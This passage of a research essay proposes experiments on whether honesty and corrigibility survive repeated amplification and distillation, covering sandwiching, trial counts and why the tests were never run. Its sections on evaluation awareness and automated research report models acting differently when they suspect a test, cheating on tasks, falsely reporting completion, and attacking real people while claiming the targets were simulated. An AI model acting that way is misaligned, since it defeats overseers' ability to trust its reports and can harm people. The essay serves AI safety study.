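The team repeats this with the bad leaf one, two, three, four and five levels below the root. If each level passes on a corrupted answer half the time, the root should change in 50, 25, 13, 6 and 3 per cent of trees. If overseers believe nine in ten corrupted answers, it should change in 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59 per cent, so depth gives little protection. With three questions at each level, the rough threshold from the discussion of hostile inputs is a pass rate of one in three. Distinguishing a rate of one in four from one in three would take about 240 planted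 leaves.

The team should plant several kinds of falsehood and report the results for each kind separately. These could include an absurd figure, a plausible summary that omits the bridge, and a passage with an instruction to repeat it.

The team can then add distillation, mixing corrupted trees into the training set at a known rate, such as one in a thousand or one in a hundred, and test the next model on clean questions. This would begin to show whether a bad answer that training treats as accepted has lasting effects, a question Vaid left open.

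Planted leaves measure how far a corruption spreads, but security amplification is supposed to make corruptions harder to cause. To test this, the team could give an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and count how many passages it writes before the system misbehaves. If one passage in 50 makes X₀ misbehave and the difficulty doubles each round, the attacker should need about 400 attempts after three rounds and 1,600 after five. After ten rounds it would need about 51,000, so the test is practical mainly for the early rounds, which are enough to show whether the difficulty is rising.

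### Results that would count against each claim

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification keeps an aligned system aligned | Xₙ with Amplify^H(Xₙ) | The group omits facts that a single copy reports, or resists correction more often |
| Distillation keeps it aligned | Amplify^H(Xₙ) with Xₙ₊₁ | The distilled model is less honest than its teacher, and training on true answers does not cause a similar loss |
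| Corrigible systems recover from small flaws | Seeded fault, first round with tenth | A fault that the overseer could see stays the same size or grows |
| Splitting contains hostile inputs | Bad leaves at depths one to five | The root changes about as often at depth five as at depth one |
| Each round makes attacks harder | Attempts needed after each round | The number stays level or falls |
| Errors do not build up | Full loop with training on true answers | Failures on questions of a fixed size become more common with each round |
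| People can oversee the process | Non-expert overseers with experts | Non-experts approve answers that experts reject, increasingly often in later rounds |

A loss of honesty that other teams replicated would refute the induction for that kind of model. A clean result over ten rounds would support the claims only for the questions, model and overseers tested, but it would still be much better evidence than exists now.

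The last row of the table depends on a comparison with experts, which is the idea behind sandwiching.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into a research design and ran a small version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Sandwiching uses a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, hence the name. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using any technique except help from the experts or their writing. The experts then check how well the non-experts did.

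The non-experts have a powerful assistant that they cannot fully trust or easily check, as everyone might with a very capable AI. Unlike people in that future, they have someone who can tell them afterwards where they went wrong. A commenter on Cotra's post argued that the main danger is a model whose work looks good to its supervisors but isn't, so human feedback alone cannot show whether a project has succeeded. The reply endorsed keeping experts out of training entirely.

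Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model until they are satisfied, and then experts compare it with a model trained under expert supervision. In the outer loop, researchers improve the technique and try again. They aim for a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them.

The experiment gave ten people 100 multiple-choice questions each, either from difficult exams or about a 5,000-word story that they could consult for only five minutes. People could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. The table leaves out one person from each group of five because, without help, those two scored far higher than the others and so didn't fit the role of non-expert.

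| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants who used the model were overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, they were right 81 per cent of the time. Bowman and colleagues say the results do not justify using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems. They had simplified the design by keeping the model fixed and using existing answer keys in place of experts. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which removed much of the difficulty because participants never had to work out for themselves whether their method was reliable.

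A sixth arm of the ten-round experiment could use sandwiching without these simplifications. Non-experts would take H's place, and H′ would learn from them. The model would change every round, and nobody would see a correct answer until the tenth round was over. If the non-experts handled 500 questions a round at ten minutes each, they would need about 830 hours over the ten rounds. A matching arm with expert overseers would show how much the lack of expertise worsens the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures this gap between non-expert and expert supervision in a study of people who describe the software they want and have it written for them.

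The experts would have to grade more than correctness. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned if it has the skill for a task but does poorly when people ask it to do the task. By that definition, a model that misreads instructions is misaligned, but a model that answers every question correctly while leaving out whatever the planner would dislike may pass. The experts should therefore see the full records and mark anything important that the model found but did not pass on. They should also count how often each overseer accepted a false subanswer and how often each rejected a true one, which would supply the two missing error rates.

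### How many trials

The number of trials depends mostly on the size of the change the team wants to detect. By convention, researchers often ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that isn't there, counting changes in either direction. To tell a success rate p₁ in one arm from p₂ in another, each arm then needs about

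n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent.

Suppose X₀ is honest in 95 per cent of trials and each round lowers this by one percentage point. Detecting the loss after one round means distinguishing 95 per cent from 94. The variances of the two arms, p(1 − p), sum to 0.0475 + 0.0564 = 0.1039, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the test needs about 8,150 trials in each arm. After ten rounds the rate is 85 per cent. The variances then sum to 0.175, but the squared difference is a hundred times larger, so the test needs only about 140 trials in each arm.

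| Rounds before the comparison | Honesty rate | Trials needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 8,150 |
| 2 | 93% | 2,200 |
| 3 | 92% | 1,060 |
| 5 | 90% | 430 |
| 10 | 85% | 140 |

If the loss of honesty accumulates over rounds, a long experiment needs far fewer graded answers than a short one, which matters most if experts do the grading. Comparing two arms takes 280 graded answers after ten rounds, against 16,300 after one. If honesty instead dropped to 94 per cent in the first round and stayed there, as the traits in the experiments of Roe and colleagues mostly did, detecting the loss after ten rounds would take no fewer graded answers than after one. A ten-round experiment is therefore good at detecting gradual drift, which is the greater danger to the induction, but poor at detecting a small loss that happens once.

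A small test that finds no difference can still have missed a sizeable one. If both arms scored 95 per cent on 140 trials, the honesty rate in the full loop could be about five points lower than in the other arm. The team would have ruled out a loss of one point per round, but not a loss of half a point per round. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change a test could have missed whenever it finds no difference.

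The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but answers to different wordings of the same question are not. Kaplan therefore counts each question once, however many wordings it has. If answers to different wordings have a correlation of 0.5, six wordings are equivalent to about 1.7 independent trials. Getting the equivalent of 140 independent trials then takes about 82 questions in six wordings each, or about 490 answers.

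Variation between training runs is easier to overlook. In the experiments of Roe and colleagues, tiny changes in the setup could decide whether a trait grew, so with only one ten-round run in each arm, the arms might differ by chance. More test questions wouldn't fix this, because they all go to the same trained model. Suppose the honesty rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of three points. Detecting a one-point difference between arms would then take about 140 complete training runs in each arm, but a ten-point difference would take only about three. This saving in training runs is a stronger reason to prefer many rounds than the saving in graded answers.

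Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n at 3,000, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about one in a thousand, so 3,000 trials without a failure rule out any higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. The voting calculation with ten subquestions required that copies fail together on no more than one question in 1,200, and establishing that would take about 3,600 questions without a shared failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million.

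Even those bounds apply only to questions like the ones in the test. A model that behaves badly only when a contractor uses a particular phrase could pass a test of three million ordinary questions, so the experiment needs the automated attacker as well as random sampling.

### Models that suspect a test

A more serious problem is that the model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Monitoring a model during ordinary use is not an easy substitute for testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

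A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

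It is hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions.

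Another experiment gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the task included a line saying it belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one task. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the added line reveals something about the test's purpose as well as its existence.

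This problem is especially likely to affect the ten-round experiment, because the loop is supposed to make models more capable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The newest model did best in each of three companies' families of closed models. If X₁₀ is better than X₀ at recognising an honesty test, its honesty score could rise while its everyday honesty fell. Or, if it misjudged the purpose of the test, as the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study sometimes did, its score could fall even though it was no less honest.

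The team can reduce this problem but not remove it. It can mix the honesty trials into the planner's ordinary work, so that a trial question about the bridge looks like an ordinary one. It can also measure how well each round's model recognises tests. Li and colleagues found that the best questions for bringing out this ability differ between models, so the team would have to choose them again for each round. Li and colleagues also found that the style of the model that wrote a transcript affects whether other models take it for a test, so a change in style over ten rounds could be mistaken for a change in awareness.

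Comparing arms also helps, because the effect of models recognizing tests should largely cancel out if every arm is equally good at it. Arms that end up with different abilities will not be equally good at it, so the best comparison for the full loop is probably training on true answers, which should produce a similar level of ability. Kaplan's data are somewhat reassuring, since the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but his models had only eight and nine billion parameters.

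Bad behaviour in the experiment should count even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was artificial. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its task during a security test. In replications, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. By that standard, a planner's assistant that hides the bridge because it believes the planner is fictional has failed the honesty trial.

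### From weak models to strong ones

Small models are the easiest to test because they detect tests less often and are cheap to train for ten rounds, but the safety claims concern much stronger models. Running the experiment at three or four model sizes would at least show a trend. In recursive self-distillation, the larger models drifted further, so a loop that is safe at 8 billion parameters might be unsafe at 32 billion.

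A trend can also break when a model gains a new ability. In Kaplan's experiments, asking questions and grading the answers tracked the drift well in a model that answers directly, but almost missed it in a model of similar size that reasons first. Yudkowsky expects corrigibility to break in a similar way once a system is more intelligent than people. Sandwiching experiments don't test this because, by design, their models are no better than the experts.

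Failures in weak models may not carry over to stronger ones. A small model might lose its willingness to accept correction because it cannot represent both that disposition and the new skill, while a larger model might keep both. Researchers could test this by repeating the failed round of training with a larger student and the same training answers. If the larger student kept the disposition, the small one probably lost it for lack of capacity. If the larger student lost it too, the answers probably did not teach the disposition, and there would be no obvious reason to expect a stronger model trained on the same kind of answers to keep it.

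## Why the experiments were not run

Most of the experiments above use methods that researchers have had for years. A search found no published explanation of why nobody measured alignment over several rounds. Some of the people who worked on iterated amplification have publicly explained why they moved to other work. Any other reasons are inferences from what models could do at the time, the cost of human labour and which methods developers preferred.

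### Reasons the researchers gave

Evans and colleagues left their 2019 projects for others to take up, and a search found no results from anyone who did.

Möhn's Farlamp project went ahead, but it depended on one person and one funder. *Announcing the Farlamp project* warns that the project might end after its next evaluation, due that December or January, if Christiano's funding stopped. Möhn was then still learning machine learning from a textbook and had not started on the code. The project ended when he left AI alignment, and a search did not find the paper he had planned to write.

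Ought gave fuller reasons. By 2022 it was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. In a public question-and-answer session that August, Ought said that choosing the right task for its early experiments with people had "felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism". It could have asked people to split up their reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether it would have worked on a simpler task. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in real use. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the Ought co-founder who posted the answer, suspected that many alignment researchers underrate the difficulty of choosing a task.

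A product eased the problem because its users bring the tasks. In one of Ought's examples, Elicit could split the question "Was this a double-blind study?" into whether the participants knew which treatment they had and whether the researchers knew. At the lowest level, a model only has to say whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo, which a person can check.

Ought saw Elicit as a continuation of its work on splitting problems, but Elicit does not test the inductive argument. Ought's safety case for Elicit is that training parts separately, each on a task people understand, gives a model less room to hide a plan than training one large model on the final answer. Distillation trains one model on final answers, so Elicit has no distillation step that could test the third premise. Ought also acknowledged that research and product goals can conflict, since building the features users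 want sometimes teaches nothing new about alignment.

Readers noticed that the experiments had stopped. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) had presented larger trees as one way to improve on the film-review results. Wei Dai later commented under the post that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether this had been the final update and what the silence implied for this family of safety methods. Nobody replied. Another reader, who had found one passing reference to security amplification in three years, asked whether people had stopped discussing it because they thought it unimportant or too hard, or because there were too few researchers. Someone answered that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

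Christiano had theoretical reasons for not running the experiments. He left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where he worked alone at first. In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he said that he had spent years mostly writing code, and added, "now I just stare at whiteboards".

His essay *My research methodology* (2021) describes this work. He thinks of a training method, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction. If he finds one, he rules the method out, even if he doesn't know how likely the story is. He finds this faster than running experiments, because it is often easier to imagine one way a method could fail than to learn how it behaves in practice.

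By this standard, Christiano had already ruled out plain iterated amplification on paper. In his story, an AI learns how the physical world works from a huge number of videos. Training finds this knowledge by a search far larger than any the finished AI could carry out, so nobody can split the search among assistants. Competitors with less careful methods will overtake the developers unless they use this knowledge. But if they use it, the AI may find a plan that looks good on camera because it involves tampering with the cameras, and the overseer and the copies cannot see what happens off screen.

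He gave Filan a simpler example. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into smaller ones, because somebody has to go and look. A trained model may simply know the height. One could split up the learning, for instance by having many people read all the training data, but the finished model can't do those pieces, and iterated amplification needs every piece to be something the current model can do.

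Christiano proposed imitative generalisation as a remedy. Training would search for the reference manual that best helped people who took it as true to predict the model's training data. He saw a limit here too, because a manual written in words can't easily hold everything that a network with a billion parameters can.

This is a documented reason for Christiano to stop relying on plain amplification, and it supports the objection that a pretrained model knows things it did not learn from H. It provides little evidence about whether honesty survives ten rounds of training, since the failure story would hold even if every round preserved alignment perfectly on the questions people can split into smaller ones. It may still explain a lack of interest in the test, because a clean result on a small model would not satisfy someone who wants a method with no plausible story of failure.

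Christiano wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. He put the chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and that only empirical work mattered, at about 50 per cent. He also told Filan that he was very interested in experiments in which people train AI systems on tasks beyond their own expertise and experts check the results, which is the idea behind sandwiching.

### Reasons inferred from the circumstances

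None of the researchers is on record as giving the reasons that follow.

Models before about 2022 had little alignment to lose. The 2018 model could not flatter anyone or hide a fact. Language models could in principle do both, but GPT-3 made so many mistakes on nested sums that its errors in a deep tree would have hidden any sign of dishonesty. As late as August 2022, Ought described models as barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers. This is probably the best explanation for why the experiments were not run in the early years. It does not explain the years since, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured a large loss of refusals in models with 14 billion parameters.

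Human labour was expensive, as OpenAI's book project had shown. A team planning ten rounds would have to pay for hundreds of hours of overseers' time before knowing whether its model was good enough to give informative results.

Splitting tasks in a fixed way also fell behind end-to-end training, in which one model learns a whole task directly. Many current models can read a book without the tree that Wu and colleagues needed. Even Ought, whose approach depended on splitting, called end-to-end training "ML's magic juice" and admitted that the best answer to some product problems might be a larger model. Once developers could get better results without splitting, they had less reason to use iterated amplification and therefore to test its safety. This explanation is weaker now that researchers again train models in loops on split tasks, though they still measure only capability.

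That suggests a more ordinary reason, which is that the people who build such loops want better models. Testing for honesty in every round adds work without raising benchmark scores. It could also produce an awkward result for a company such as Deep Cogito, which calls its method an alignment strategy.

### What a negative result would show

Failures in experiments with people are also hard to interpret. In one online exchange, a reader asked whether iterated amplification could work even if no group of people with limited time, none of whom had read the textbook, ever solved its hardest exercise. The respondent agreed that it could. A small group would probably fail without extra tricks, such as reusing answers to repeated subquestions or having a model do some of the splitting. Ought had discussed such tricks from early on. According to the same reply, Ought tended to choose experiments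 that would support a safety argument if they succeeded, rather than experiments whose failure would show that the idea was wrong.

Ought's relay programmers worked about six days in total, while the ten-level tree that Christiano once discussed with a reader would take 1.1 billion working days. A failure of the small tree would not show that the large one would also fail.

Experiments can't do much to test a claim if no failure at a feasible scale counts against it. A better design would check whether accuracy rises as trees get larger. Ought's film-review experiment came close to this but was too small to show a trend. Stuhlmüller raised a similar question about experiments on debate, asking how far their negative results came from having judges who see only a small part of the material, and how far from incidental choices about how people could interact with the models.

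A failed alignment test is harder to blame on small scale than a failed capability test. A defender can say that a small tree solved few problems because it was small. But under the induction, alignment should survive every round, including the early ones with small trees. If X₁ concealed facts that Amplify^H(X₀) had reported, that would be evidence against the third premise, whatever a larger tree might do. The defender could still argue that the first premise failed because H was careless or X₀ was never aligned. A team could limit this argument by measuring H's care and X₀'s alignment before training starts, and by agreeing beforehand on what counts as good enough.

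John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that splitting problems among people rarely works. Ought's relay results fit this view well. Finding the right split is often the hard part, and people who each work on one piece can't easily notice that the split was wrong. A bad split of this kind hid the suspicious assistant in the gardening conversation.

One common reply is that companies divide up hard work every day, but their employees share a great deal of context and can talk to each other, whereas copies in an amplification tree start fresh and see one question each. Christiano pointed out to Filan that if one person can recognise a good answer, enough people can find one by trying possibilities, without any clever way of splitting the question. This is true, but such a search is very slow and depends on people recognising good answers, which Ought's judges often failed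 to do.

The best reply to Wentworth's objection is that amplification proceeds in small steps, so people don't have to split a hard problem into ten-minute pieces. The planner in the second round, for example, has an assistant that can already compare total costs. However, as Christiano explained to Filan, running the training backwards breaks the hardest task the model learned into simpler and simpler pieces. If some important task can't be broken down this way, the model can't learn it through small steps. Wentworth's objection therefore raises serious doubt about how capable the method can become. It matters less to the safety test, which can use questions that people already know how to split, such as which of two bus lines costs more.

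### Whether the obstacles remain

Most of the inferred obstacles are smaller in December 2026 than they were in 2019, partly because AI agents can now run alignment experiments themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic, is the clearest example. In the study, research agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and get a score from a separate evaluator.

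For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150.

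Based on these figures, training time no longer seems to prevent the experiments, at least for small models. At 30 minutes of training per round, five arms of ten rounds would take 25 hours on one processor, and three runs of each arm would take 75. Producing the trees' answers would take more time, perhaps a lot more. The main expense would be human overseers. Ten rounds need about 830 hours of overseeing, which would cost about $125,000 with experts paid $150 an hour. Agents could do this work for about $3,300, but the experiment would then no longer test whether people can oversee the process.

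Agents could do much of the rest, because many of the measurements have known answers. If the team has put the bridge repair in the records, a program can check whether the model mentions it. A program can also check planted leaves, refusals and attempts by an automated attacker. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because benchmarks could score them, and they contrast such work with tasks that are hard to supervise, including research on scalable oversight.

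Their agents try to raise the safety scores, but an agent testing the induction should only report them, so this part of the set-up would have to change. An agent with a reason to want a clean result after ten rounds might adjust the training until the model did well on the honesty questions. Chen and colleagues found that improvements on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. They used the operating system to block the agents' access to their final benchmark, and the ten-round experiment could protect its honesty questions in the same way.

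Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are more doubtful about automating alignment research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They say the second group includes deciding what a measurement, such as a score on an honesty test, implies about how a powerful system would behave, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. Agents could do every crisp step properly and still help produce a badly overconfident safety assessment without meaning to mislead anyone.

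Their argument applies to the ten-round experiment. An agent could run all five arms and count every omission correctly, but someone would still have to judge whether the honesty questions capture corrigibility, and whether a steady score at 8 billion parameters means anything for a much larger model. Agents can also spoil a test in ways that people would not think to check. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The institute's researchers also cite results for two models from earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 per cent of samples.

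A team that let agents judge the results would also be assuming much of what it wanted to find out. In the plan that the institute's researchers examine, people check the first generation of agents, and each generation then provides the evidence that the next is safe, which is also the form of Christiano's induction for iterated amplification. Splitting the judgement into easier parts would not clearly help, because existing methods for this have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. People would have to keep the final judgement, which is feasible for one experiment on small models but would get harder as the research grew.

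A search up to December 2026 found no group that has announced funding or plans for a test of alignment over several rounds of amplification. In 2022, Ought named three researchers elsewhere who were interested in splitting up reasoning: Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. Bowman published a sandwiching experiment later that year, but it kept its model fixed. Christiano still runs the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His profile at MATS, a research training programme, lists interests including monitoring, formal methods and training methods for alignment, but does not mention amplification (MATS's *Paul Christiano*).

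Teams that already train models in loops on split tasks are probably the closest to being able to run the test. For example, Lee and colleagues could ask their model Kaplan's questions about accepting correction and passing up resources, once before the first cycle and again after each one. Each check would require 360 answers.
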